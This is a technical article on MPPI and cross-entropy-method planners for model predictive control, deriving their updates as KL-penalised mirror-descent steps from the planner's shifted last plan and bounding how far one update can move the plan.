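# MPPI and cross-entropy planning as bounded steps from the planner's own last plan

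## How a sampling planner reuses its last plan

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) and the cross-entropy method (CEM) choose actions by random search inside a model. Each draws hundreds or thousands of variations on a plan, uses the model to predict where each variation would lead, and moves the plan toward the ones that score best. Neither needs derivatives, so both work with objectives that jump from one value to another, or with a neural network as the model.

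CEM began in the 1990s as a way to estimate the probabilities of rare events. *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to robots that have to replan many times a second. MPPI comes from control theory. *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (Williams, Drews and colleagues, 2017) tested it on a one-fifth-scale car on a dirt track, with CEM as the baseline, and reports on more than 1,700 laps. Both algorithms are now also used to plan with world models, neural networks trained to predict how an environment responds to actions. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) reports at least five recent papers, each with its own version of CEM.

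### The planning loop

Both algorithms run inside a scheme called model predictive control (MPC). Take a car in some state $x_0$: a position, a heading, a speed. A control is what the planner can set at one instant, such as a steering angle and a throttle level. A plan is a list of $H$ controls, $u = (u_0, \dots, u_{H-1})$, and $H$ is the horizon. The planner predicts with its model the states $x_1, \dots, x_H$ that a candidate plan would produce, and adds up a cost:

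$$J(u) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} c(x_h, u_h) + c_{\text{end}}(x_H).$$

Here $c$ is the penalty at each time step and $c_{\text{end}}$ is the penalty on the plan's final state. The planner compares many candidates, settles on one plan, and executes only its first control. It then observes the state the car actually reached and plans again, over a window that ends one time step later. Each pass through this loop is called a replanning step.

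The planning horizon is usually much shorter than the task. *An Online Learning Approach to Model Predictive Control* (Wagener, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes MPC as solving a small problem just well enough to act sensibly now, and relying on solving it again a moment later. Each plan is a fixed list of controls that doesn't adjust to unexpected events, but constant replanning lets the controller respond to them. Replanning also has to be fast. Williams and colleagues give the example of 1,200 candidate plans, each 2.5 seconds long, scored 40 times a second, which takes about 4.8 million calls to the vehicle model every second.

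$J$ is a proxy cost. The model behind it may be wrong, and the cost function may omit things that people care about. Classical MPC often uses a carefully designed terminal cost and a set of permitted final states to prove stability. Honda (2025) points out in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* that the sampling methods do not require this structure, so the framework does not provide such a proof.

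### MPPI and CEM, line by line

The simplest sampling planner draws one batch of random plans and picks the best. Honda calls this random shooting and notes that the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of control values to choose. MPPI and CEM do better because they keep a Gaussian distribution over plans and improve it. Its mean $\mu$ is the nominal plan, which is the planner's current best sequence of controls, and its covariance $\Sigma$ sets how widely the candidates scatter around $\mu$. Both algorithms draw $N$ candidates at a time.

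One replanning step of MPPI runs as follows.

1. Observe the current state and set $\mu$ to a starting plan.
2. Draw $N$ candidate plans $u^{(1)}, \dots, u^{(N)}$ from $\mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)$.
3. Run each candidate through the model and compute its cost $J_i = J(u^{(i)})$.
4. Give each candidate the weight $w_i = \exp(-J_i/\tau) \,/\, \sum_j \exp(-J_j/\tau)$.
5. Replace the nominal plan by the weighted average, $\mu \leftarrow \sum_i w_i u^{(i)}$, and leave $\Sigma$ alone.
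6. Repeat lines 2 to 5 until they have run $K$ times.
7. Execute the first control, $\mu_0$.

Each pass through lines 2 to 5 is an inner iteration. In practice, programmers subtract the lowest cost in the batch from every $J_i$ before taking exponentials, which helps prevent numerical errors and leaves the weights unchanged.

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in cost affect the weights. If one plan costs 1 unit less than another, its weight is 2.7 times as large at $\tau = 1$ and about 22,000 times as large at $\tau = 0.1$. The average approaches the lowest-cost candidate as $\tau$ falls toward zero, while a large $\tau$ weights all candidates almost equally, so $\mu$ barely moves.

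CEM replaces the weights with a cut-off, and it adjusts the spread as well as the mean.

1. Observe the current state, set $\mu$ to a starting plan and $\Sigma$ to a starting width.
2. Draw $N$ candidate plans from $\mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)$.
3. Run each through the model and compute its cost $J_i$.
4. Keep the $qN$ candidates with the lowest cost, the elites, and discard the rest.
5. Refit the Gaussian: set $\mu$ to the mean of the elites and $\Sigma$ to their covariance.
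6. Repeat lines 2 to 5 until they have run $K$ times.
7. Execute the first control, $\mu_0$.

The elite fraction $q$ plays the same role as $\tau$ in MPPI. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) gives typical numbers for planning with a learned model: 300 candidates, 10 elites and 15 inner iterations, so $q$ is one thirtieth. Implementations differ over line 5. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) refits the full covariance, while Pinneri and colleagues keep only its diagonal and blend the new values with the old, because a handful of elites provides little data for estimating so many parameters.

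The textbook versions also differ in $K$. Honda presents MPPI with one inner iteration, because when $\Sigma$ is fixed, the best-fitting mean is a single weighted average. CEM needs several because the distribution has to narrow in stages. Implementations don't always keep to these distinctions. The planner in *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) also runs MPPI for several inner iterations, and *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) describes a hybrid that selects elites and then weights them exponentially.

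### Which control the system receives

Line 7 executes the first control of the mean plan, which is the usual choice. Pinneri and colleagues point out that the planner never evaluated this mean, because it scored the candidates and then averaged some of them. If half the good plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average may drive straight at it. Pinneri and colleagues' improved CEM therefore executes the first control of the best candidate it has seen, and adds the mean to the candidates in the last inner iteration so that the mean can still be chosen.

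Other planners execute a random draw. *TD-MPC2* (2023), a system that learns its world model and plans in it with MPPI, samples the executed action from the final Gaussian. *Learning to Optimize in Model Predictive Control* (Sacks and Boots, 2022) allows either a sample or the mean. This choice affects what can be proved, because a bound on how often a distribution produces bad actions applies to a random draw from that distribution but does not automatically apply to its mean.

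### The warm start

Line 1 of both procedures asks for a starting plan. After the first replanning step the planner already has a good candidate, namely the plan it has just made. It has executed the first control of that plan, but the other $H-1$ controls were meant for exactly the moments that come next. So the planner slides them forward by one slot and searches from there. This is the warm start, and the operation that slides the plan is the shift operator, $\Phi$:

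$$\Phi(\mu_0, \mu_1, \dots, \mu_{H-1}) = (\mu_1, \mu_2, \dots, \mu_{H-1}, \,?\,).$$

Wagener and colleagues explain that reusing the last plan saves work because two successive planning problems share every control except the first of the old one and the last of the new one. If the model is accurate and nothing unexpected happens, the old plan, shifted forward one step, is nearly as good for the new problem as the original was for the old.

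Wagener and colleagues give two ways to fill the empty last slot. The first, which Pinneri and colleagues use, copies the neighbouring control, so a plan that ended in a left turn now ends in a slightly longer one. The second inserts a fixed default, such as zero, which is then the only control in the starting plan that doesn't come from an earlier plan.

A control that enters in the last slot moves through all $H$ positions before the planner executes it, and the planner revises it $K$ times at each position. Pinneri and colleagues use a horizon of $H = 30$ and give ordinary CEM $K = 3$ inner iterations when the budget is 300 samples per replanning step, so the planner updates each such control 90 times before executing it.

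The planner also needs a rule for setting the Gaussian's width when it replans. Basic MPPI keeps $\Sigma$ constant. Pinneri and colleagues shift the mean and reset the width to its initial value at every replanning step, while TD-MPC2 shifts both the mean and the width.

Some planners shift the plan on a different schedule. Planners in Maes and colleagues' platform can execute several controls before planning again. *MPPI-based Informative Trajectory Planning for Search and Capture of Drifting Targets* (2026) describes a boat controller that replans more often than it shifts its plan, because each slot in the plan covers several control intervals. Between shifts, it reuses the last plan unchanged.

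The warm start is also not universal. *Sample-efficient Real-time Planning with Curiosity Cross-Entropy Method and Contrastive Learning* (2023) resets CEM to zero mean and unit variance at every replanning step to avoid getting stuck near a mediocre plan. The planner in *Bilinear World Models* (2026) also restarts from zero mean unless the user supplies a starting sequence. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) compares reusing the old plan with discarding it in a system that plans only some of the time, so the old plan is out of date when planning resumes. Shifting the old plan by the number of missed steps did no better than discarding it, within statistical error. A learned policy supplied 24 of the 512 candidates in each search, so the planner had fresh suggestions in both cases.

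A cold start begins every search from the same Gaussian. Designers centre it on zero for convenience, even though zero control means neither braking nor steering for a fast-moving car.

Warm starts can also fail. A hard enough knock to the car can make all the candidates useless, since they cluster around a plan made for a different situation. To guard against this, Williams and colleagues sample fewer than one percent of their candidates around zero control instead of around the last plan.

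### Measuring a step

To say how far an update has moved a plan, one needs a distance between probability distributions. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution $p$ and an old one $p_0$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(u)}{p_0(u)}\right].$$

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. For two Gaussians with the same covariance it takes a simple form, which Williams and colleagues use:

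$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu', \Sigma) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu' - \mu)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}(\mu' - \mu).$$

This KL divergence is half the squared distance between the means, measured in standard deviations. If a steering control has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, an update that moves the mean to 0.3 moves it by one standard deviation, so the divergence is 0.5. A move of two standard deviations would give 2. When the controls in a plan vary independently, their divergences add, so 30 controls that each move by half a standard deviation give a total of $30 \times 0.125 = 3.75$.

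When the covariances differ, as they do after a CEM refit, the formula has extra terms and the divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. With equal means and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the divergence is about 0.32 from the narrow Gaussian to the wide one and about 0.81 the other way round.

The quantity inside the logarithm, $p(u)/p_0(u)$, is the density ratio, which is how many times as likely an outcome is under the new distribution as under the old one. In the steering example it is 1.6 at the new mean of 0.3 and 0.6 at the old mean of 0. It is 12 at 0.9, three old standard deviations from the old mean, and 90 at 1.5, and it keeps growing without limit beyond that. An update can therefore be small on average, with a KL divergence of only 0.5, and still make some rare control ninety times as likely as before. This makes the average a poor measure of an update's safety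 if the rare controls are the dangerous ones.

A trust region limits how far one update may move from the current solution, through either a hard constraint or a penalty. In the steering example, suppose the expected cost falls by 1 for each unit that the mean moves to the right. A constraint that holds the KL divergence to 0.02 then allows a move of 0.2 standard deviations, or 0.06. Adding a penalty of 1.5 times the KL divergence to the cost produces the same move. If the slope of the cost doubles, the constrained update still moves the mean by 0.06, but the penalised update moves it by 0.12. The penalty sets no fixed limit, so a steep enough slope can produce a move of any size.

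Wagener and colleagues show that MPPI and CEM both belong to a family of updates with a penalty of this second kind, which measures distance from the shifted last plan. The planner thus has something like a trust region, re-centred on the shifted last plan at each step. In the steering example, fifteen moves of 0.06 in one direction take the mean to 0.9, three standard deviations from where it began, though no single move breaks the limit. If $J$ omits some harm $C$, the scores will not stop this drift either. The penalty keeps each plan close to the last one but does not ensure that the plans stay near acceptable behaviour.

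## The MPPI update as a mirror-descent step

The exponential weights in MPPI contain an implicit penalty for leaving the last plan. A short derivation makes this penalty explicit and leads to a limit, measured in standard deviations, on how far one update can move the plan.

### From a penalty to a weighted average

Write $\pi$ for the sampling distribution $\mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)$. Suppose the planner could pick any distribution $p$ over plans, Gaussian or not, and wanted a low expected cost without straying far from $\pi$. It would solve

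$$\min_p \; \mathbb{E}_p[J] + \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi).$$

Moving one unit of KL divergence away from $\pi$ is worthwhile only if it lowers the expected cost by more than the temperature $\tau$.

Fazlyab, Sharifi and Wang (2026), in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, prove in a few lines that the solution is the reweighted distribution

$$\rho(u) = \frac{\pi(u)\, e^{-J(u)/\tau}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{-J(u)/\tau}\big].$$

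Solving this definition for $J$ gives $J(u) = -\tau \log Z - \tau \log(\rho(u)/\pi(u))$. Substituting that into the objective gives, for every $p$,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[J] + \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) = -\tau \log Z + \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \rho).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $p$. The second is zero when $p = \rho$ and positive otherwise, so $\rho$ is the only minimiser.

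In general $\rho$ is not Gaussian. With an obstacle straight ahead, it may have one hump on each side. MPPI needs a Gaussian to sample from next time, so it refits: it keeps $\Sigma$ and looks for the mean $\mu'$ that makes $\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(\mu', \Sigma))$ as small as possible. The only part of that divergence that depends on $\mu'$ is half the average squared distance from $\mu'$ to a plan drawn from $\rho$, and the mean of $\rho$ minimises an average squared distance. Hence

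$$\mu' = \mathbb{E}_\rho[u] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[u\, e^{-J(u)/\tau}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{-J(u)/\tau}\big]}.$$

Replacing both expectations by averages over the $N$ candidates gives lines 4 and 5 of the procedure.

*Acceleration of Gradient-based Path Integral Method* (Okada and Taniguchi, 2017) derives the same formula from mirror descent, a generalisation of gradient descent. Each step of mirror descent minimises a linear approximation of the objective plus a penalty on the distance from the current point, and the distance need not be Euclidean. The paper applies mirror descent to probability densities. The expected cost $\mathbb{E}_p[J]$ is linear in $p$, so the linear approximation is exact. With KL divergence as the distance and $1/\tau$ as the step size, each step solves the minimisation problem above.

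The error in mirror descent provably shrinks in proportion to $1/j$ after $j$ steps. Okada and Taniguchi assume that MPPI shares this rate because the updates look alike, but they don't account for MPPI's refit. Mirror descent on densities would carry $\rho$ itself into the next step, including any multiple peaks, whereas MPPI replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same mean.

### How far one exact update can move the plan

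Suppose the proxy cost has range $R$, meaning that the most expensive plan costs at most $R$ more than the cheapest. Measure the move of the mean in standard deviations, $\|v\| = \sqrt{v^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}v}$. Then one exact update, with true expectations in place of sample averages, satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi) \le \frac{R^2}{8\tau^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\mu' - \mu\| \le \frac{R}{2\tau}.$$

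Both inequalities are derived here.

For the first, switch the weighting on gradually. Let $s$ run from 0 to 1 and define $\Lambda(s) = \log \mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{-sJ/\tau}]$, so that $\Lambda(0) = 0$ and $\Lambda(1) = \log Z$. Differentiating shows that $\Lambda'(s)$ is the mean of $-J/\tau$, and $\Lambda''(s)$ its variance, under the partly reweighted density proportional to $\pi\, e^{-sJ/\tau}$. Since $\log(\rho/\pi) = -J/\tau - \log Z$, integration by parts gives

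$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi) = \Lambda'(1) - \Lambda(1) = \int_0^1 s\, \Lambda''(s)\, ds.$$

A quantity confined to an interval of length $R/\tau$ has variance at most $R^2/(4\tau^2)$, with equality when half the probability is at each end. Multiplying this bound by the integral of $s$ from 0 to 1, which is $1/2$, gives $R^2/(8\tau^2)$.

The second inequality needs a relation between $\rho$, the old Gaussian $\pi$ and the refitted Gaussian $\pi' = \mathcal{N}(\mu', \Sigma)$:

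$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi) = \mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi') + \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi).$$

To prove it, we subtract $\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi')$ from the left side, which leaves $\mathbb{E}_\rho[\log(\pi'/\pi)]$. The two Gaussians share a covariance, so their quadratic terms cancel and $\log(\pi'(u)/\pi(u))$ is a linear function of $u$ plus a constant. Its average depends only on the mean of the distribution, and $\rho$ and $\pi'$ have the same mean. So the average under $\rho$ equals that under $\pi'$, which is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi)$.

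The refit therefore cannot lengthen the step, in the sense that $\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi)$ is no larger than $\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi)$. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, the divergence is half the squared distance between the means, so $\tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu' - \mu\|^2 \le R^2/(8\tau^2)$ and hence $\|\mu' - \mu\| \le R/(2\tau)$.

If every plan has a cost between 10 and 14 and the temperature is 4, the nominal plan moves by at most half a standard deviation. This bound applies to the whole plan. If 30 controls all moved equally, each could move by at most 0.09 standard deviations, but the bound also allows one control to move by the full half standard deviation while the others stay fixed.

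The bound is fairly tight when costs vary little relative to $\tau$. If the cost is 0 for every plan on one side of $\mu$ and $R$ for every plan on the other, the exact update moves $\mu$ 80 percent of the distance the bound allows when $R/\tau$ is small. At $R = \tau$, it moves $\mu$ by 0.37 standard deviations, against a limit of 0.5. A convergence proof in *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2026) implies a much looser limit of $e^{R/\tau}\sqrt{d}$ standard deviations, where $d$ is the number of control values in the plan. With 30 values and $R = \tau$, that limit is about 15 standard deviations.

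When $R/\tau$ is large a different argument does better. The reweighted distribution solves the penalised problem, so it must score at least as well as staying put, and staying put incurs no penalty. That means $\mathbb{E}_\rho[J] + \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi) \le \mathbb{E}_\pi[J]$, or

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[J] - J_{\min}}{\tau},$$

with $J_{\min}$ the lowest possible cost. The right side is at most $R/\tau$, which is smaller than $R^2/(8\tau^2)$ once $R$ exceeds $8\tau$.

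### Unbounded costs and finite batches

Many cost functions, such as squared distance from a target, have no upper limit, which makes $R$ infinite. The last inequality still holds as long as the average cost under $\pi$ is finite, but the limit it gives depends on how bad the current plan is and can't be fixed in advance.

A quadratic cost shows what happens. For a single control with standard deviation $\sigma$ and cost $\tfrac{a}{2}(u - u^*)^2$, the reweighted distribution is again Gaussian, and the exact update is

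$$\mu' = \mu + \frac{a\sigma^2}{a\sigma^2 + \tau}\,(u^* - \mu).$$

Each update moves the mean a fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum $u^*$ and never overshoots it. If the fraction is one tenth and the optimum is 100 standard deviations away, the mean moves 10 standard deviations in one update.

*Consensus-Based Optimization of Path-Integral Free Energy for Model Predictive Control* (Inoue, Huang and Kalise, 2026) treats obstacles as hard constraints by assigning infinite cost, and therefore zero weight, to any plan that hits one. If a fraction $f$ of the sampling distribution is admissible and the cost has range $R$ among admissible plans, then by the argument above the divergence is at most $\log(1/f) + R^2/(8\tau^2)$. The first term comes from discarding the inadmissible plans. When one plan in a hundred is admissible, this term is 4.6, which allows a move of three standard deviations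 however high the temperature.

A real planner samples a finite batch of candidates, which can tighten or loosen the limit. The new mean is a weighted average of the candidates, so it can't be farther from $\mu$ than the farthest candidate. In a plan with $d$ control values, the farthest of $N$ candidates is on average at most $\sqrt{d} + \sqrt{2 \log N}$ standard deviations from $\mu$. This cap holds for any cost function and temperature.

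In practice the cap set by the batch may limit the step more than $R/(2\tau)$ does. Wang and colleagues simulate a quadrotor that follows a heart-shaped path, with $\tau = 0.25$ and 1,024 candidates, each described by 24 numbers. Their cost divides the squared position error by $0.025^2$, so straying 10 centimetres from the path at a single time step adds 16 to a candidate's cost. That alone puts $R/(2\tau)$ at 32 standard deviations or more, while the batch keeps the new mean within about 8.6 standard deviations of the old one.

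A finite batch also adds noise. If every plan has the same cost, then $R = 0$ and the exact update does not move, but the sample average still lands about $\sqrt{d/N}$ standard deviations from $\mu$. For $d = 30$ control values, that is 0.17 with $N = 1{,}000$ candidates and 0.68 with $N = 64$. So the inequality $\|\mu' - \mu\| \le R/(2\tau)$ does not strictly hold for the algorithm in practice. Fazlyab and colleagues also point out that the weighted sample average is biased, because the same random batch appears in the numerator and the denominator.

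### Mirror descent on the shifted plan

Wagener and colleagues' framework, dynamic mirror descent MPC, includes the warm start in the update. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of the sampling distribution and $\tilde\theta_t$ for their values after the shift. At each replanning step the planner computes

$$\theta_t = \arg\min_\theta \; \gamma \langle g_t, \theta \rangle + D_\psi(\theta \,\|\, \tilde\theta_t), \qquad \tilde\theta_{t+1} = \Phi(\theta_t).$$

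Here $g_t$ is the gradient of a loss at the shifted plan, $\gamma$ is a step size and $\Phi$ is the shift operator. The penalty $D_\psi$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a convex function $\psi$ at $\theta$ rises above its tangent at $\tilde\theta_t$:

$$D_\psi(\theta \,\|\, \tilde\theta) = \psi(\theta) - \psi(\tilde\theta) - \langle \nabla\psi(\tilde\theta),\, \theta - \tilde\theta\rangle.$$

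When $\psi$ is half the squared length, the Bregman divergence is half the squared Euclidean distance and the update is plain gradient descent. Other choices of $\psi$ make the divergence a KL divergence, whose direction depends on which parameters describe the distribution. Wagener and colleagues describe Gaussians by their natural parameters, which reduce to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ when $\Sigma$ is fixed. The penalty is then $\mathrm{KL}(\text{old} \,\|\, \text{new})$, the reverse of the divergence in the derivation above.

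The order of the arguments in the KL divergence makes no difference to MPPI, which keeps the covariance fixed, but it matters for CEM, which the same framework covers with a different loss. $\mathrm{KL}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{old})$ is large when the new distribution gives high probability to plans that the old one almost never produced, whereas $\mathrm{KL}(\text{old} \,\|\, \text{new})$ is large when the new distribution gives very little probability to plans that used to be common. If the concern is that the planner will try something unprecedented, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{old})$ is the one to limit.

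The loss that produces MPPI is the exponential utility, $\ell(\theta) = -\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[e^{-J/\tau}]$. With $\Sigma$ fixed, its gradient with respect to the natural parameter is $\tilde\mu - \mathbb{E}_\rho[u]$, and the minimisation gives

$$\mu_t = (1-\gamma)\,\tilde\mu_t + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_\rho[u].$$

MPPI is the case $\gamma = 1$, where the new plan is the weighted average. A smaller $\gamma$ moves the plan only part of the way there and reduces the bound to $\gamma R/(2\tau)$.

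Control theorists call this loss risk-seeking. When $\tau$ is large, $\tau\ell$ is close to the average cost minus a multiple of its variance, so if two plans have the same average cost, the one whose variations differ more in cost has the lower loss. Very high-cost variations hardly count against a plan, since a variation whose cost is $50\tau$ above the lowest and one whose cost is $500\tau$ above it both receive almost no weight.

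Wagener and colleagues tested the step size on a simulated cartpole, a cart that moves back and forth to swing a pole upright and balance it. The planner's model had the wrong pole length. With the exponential utility, larger batches of candidates allowed larger steps. With 1,000 candidates, step sizes above 1, which move the plan past the weighted average, did significantly better than MPPI's step size of 1 over a wide range of temperatures.

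Their second test used the one-fifth-scale AutoRally car. In simulation, 192 candidates with a well-chosen step size came within a couple of seconds per lap of 3,840 candidates with a step size of 1. They then drove the real car at two target speeds, with these lap times in seconds:

| Target speed | Candidates | Step size 1 (MPPI) | Step size 0.8 | Step size 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m/s | 1,920 | 31.76 ± 0.55 | 31.81 ± 0.21 | 32.83 ± 0.31 |
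| 9 m/s | 64 | 33.74 ± 0.78 | 33.84 ± 0.80 | 33.61 ± 0.74 |
| 11 m/s | 64 | 31.05 ± 0.67 | not run | 30.30 ± 0.56 |

The first two rows can't be compared with each other because the batteries were weaker in the runs with 64 candidates. Within each row the lap times differ little, and with 1,920 candidates the shorter step was slightly slower. At 11 m/s the car's behaviour differed more than its lap times. With a step size of 1 it often wobbled, once turned around, and crashed in one trial, while with a step size of 0.6 it drove smoothly.

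Wagener and colleagues attribute this to noise. A batch of 64 gives only a rough estimate of the weighted average, and moving part of the way towards that estimate reduces the effect of its errors. So the shorter step made driving safer in these experiments by helping the planner minimise $J$. The experiments do not test whether it helps against a harm that $J$ leaves out.

Okada and Taniguchi make the steps longer by adding momentum, so that each update repeats a fraction of the one before. They report much faster convergence on simulated control problems. If the fraction is 0.8 and successive updates all point the same way, the step in a single iteration can grow to as much as five times $R/(2\tau)$.

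### The same update as descent on a free energy

Once the planner has solved the penalised problem for a given $\pi$, the value that remains is $-\tau \log Z$. Physicists call a quantity of this form a free energy. Fazlyab and colleagues treat it as a function of the nominal plan,

$$F(\mu) = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)}\big[e^{-J(u)/\tau}\big],$$

and ask what MPPI does to it over many inner iterations. $F(\mu)$ always lies between the lowest possible cost and the average cost of plans drawn around $\mu$. Minimising it means looking for the sampling distribution from which the penalised problem has the best solution.

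The gradient of $F$ is $-\tau\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbb{E}_\rho[u] - \mu)$. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of this vector from $\mu$, and preconditioned gradient descent first multiplies the vector by a matrix that rescales its directions. With the matrix $\Sigma/\tau$ and a step size $\eta$ of 1, the factors cancel, leaving the MPPI update $\mu' = \mathbb{E}_\rho[u]$. Wang and colleagues describe the same step as a natural gradient step, which measures distance by how much the distribution changes instead of how much its parameters change.

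In this reading, the KL penalty discourages $\rho$ from moving far from $\pi$ within one update, but it doesn't bound the total movement over many updates, because the planner also moves $\pi$ toward $\rho$ each time. The objective has no term for the distance from the initial plan. Fazlyab and colleagues note that if $\pi$ could be any distribution, it could equal $\rho$ and the penalty would vanish. They restrict $\pi$ to a simple family, such as Gaussians with a fixed covariance. This keeps the sampling distribution from collapsing onto a point but doesn't limit where its centre can move.

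A similar point holds without sampling. Feng and Lu (2026), in *Mirror Descent for Deterministic Optimal Control*, update a single control trajectory using gradients and a Bregman penalty on the distance from the previous trajectory. They prove that the method converges to the minimum of the objective when the costs have a suitable convex structure. The penalty affects how many steps this takes but not where the trajectories settle, and it vanishes at the end, when successive trajectories coincide.

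Does each MPPI update actually lower $F$? Fazlyab and colleagues answer with a condition on the covariance. After preconditioning, the curvature of $F$ is

$$I - \Sigma^{-1/2}\, \mathrm{Cov}_\rho(u)\, \Sigma^{-1/2},$$

which compares the spread of the reweighted plans with the spread of the sampled ones. If $L$ is the largest magnitude this curvature reaches, any step size below $2/L$ lowers $F$. For a bounded set of permitted plans with diameter $D$, they show that a step size of 1 is small enough whenever the smallest variance in $\Sigma$ is at least $D^2/12$. They draw a design rule from this, that the sampling distribution must not be too narrow.

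The rule requires a large variance. If a plan has 30 controls, each limited to values between −1 and 1, then $D^2$ is 120 and the variance would have to be 10. The standard deviation would then be more than three times the largest allowed control.

Descent does not in fact need the condition, and the relation between $\rho$, $\pi$ and $\pi'$ shows why. The following argument is derived here. Keep $\rho$ as it is and swap $\pi$ for $\pi'$ in the penalised objective. The expected cost stays the same and the penalty falls by $\tau\,[\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi) - \mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi')]$, which equals $\tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi)$. Choosing the best distribution for $\pi'$ can only lower the objective further. Therefore

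$$F(\mu') \le F(\mu) - \tfrac{\tau}{2}\|\mu' - \mu\|^2$$

for any covariance. Statisticians use the same reasoning to show that expectation–maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables, never makes the fit worse. The curvature formula agrees: a covariance is never negative, so the curvature never exceeds 1, and only this upper limit matters for descent. Every step size between 0 and 2 lowers $F$, which fits the cartpole runs that did well with steps above 1. The demanding condition arises because Fazlyab and colleagues also limit how negative the curvature can be.

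Fazlyab and colleagues illustrate the analysis with two problems. The first is a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard test case in which the system is linear and the cost quadratic. A point with a position and a velocity must come to rest at the origin within 10 time steps, and the planner draws 1,000 candidates per iteration. Here $L$ has a closed form, $1 - \tau/(\tau + \sigma^2\lambda)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the sampling variance and $\lambda$ the largest curvature of the cost. This is the same fraction as in the quadratic example above. When $L$ is about 0.1, MPPI covers a tenth of the remaining distance in the steepest direction, and they find that the longer step $\eta = 1/L$ converges faster. They also report that the method beats gradient descent with finite differences, which estimates slopes by perturbing the plan slightly.

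The second problem is a Dubins car, a simplified vehicle that moves at constant speed and whose only control is steering. It has to cross a field of obstacles to reach a target, and the planner uses 1,024 candidates and a horizon of 20 steps. Standard MPPI, with one inner iteration, reached an average cost of 26.14 and took a visibly roundabout path. Five inner iterations lowered the cost by about 8 percent to 23.98, and ten lowered it by about another half a percent to 23.85. Runtime rose from 16.8 seconds with one iteration to 34.4 with five and 47.8 with ten. These are averages over three random seeds, without error bars.

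The cost in these figures is $J$, so they show that more iterations improve the planner's own objective, not how those iterations affect a hidden cost $C$. The proofs are also limited to the exact update with a fixed starting state. Fazlyab and colleagues say that the behaviour with finite samples, and with replanning as the state changes, remains to be worked out.

Inoue and colleagues look more closely at what a low free energy rewards when some plans are forbidden. They split $F$ into two parts:

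$$F(\mu) = -\tau \log \Pr(\text{admissible}) \;-\; \tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-J/\tau} \,\big|\, \text{admissible}\big].$$

The second part is a soft minimum of the cost among admissible variations. The first is a penalty that grows with the share of variations that are forbidden, so it pushes MPPI away from obstacles. This penalty is small at low temperatures. With $\tau = 1$, it is 0.7 for a plan with half of its variations in collision and 4.6 for a plan with 99 percent in collision, so a modest reduction in $J$ can outweigh it.

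Inoue and colleagues treat the short step as a defect, because MPPI updates a single plan from nearby samples and can miss a distant route with a much lower free energy. Their planner keeps several nominal plans and pulls each toward a weighted consensus, by an amount that depends on the plan's distance from it. At high temperatures, it found plans with lower free energy than either MPPI or several MPPI searches run in parallel, using the same number of model simulations. The planner is designed to jump between distant routes, and the limit of $R/(2\tau)$ does not apply to those jumps.

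### A fixed penalty or a fixed radius

A planner can also limit its steps with a constraint instead of a penalty. Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control Using Trust Regions*, replace the penalised problem by

$$\min_p \; \mathbb{E}_p[J] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) \le \varepsilon.$$

The bound on each planning step is borrowed from reinforcement learning, where relative entropy policy search (REPS, 2010) and trust region policy optimization (TRPO, 2015) constrain the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one.

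The solution still has the form $\rho \propto \pi\, e^{-J/\tau}$, but the planner now computes $\tau$ at every update, as the multiplier that makes the constraint hold. $\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi)$ falls steadily as $\tau$ rises, so each radius corresponds to one temperature. Refitting the Gaussian with a fixed covariance cannot increase this divergence, so the new Gaussian also stays inside the radius.

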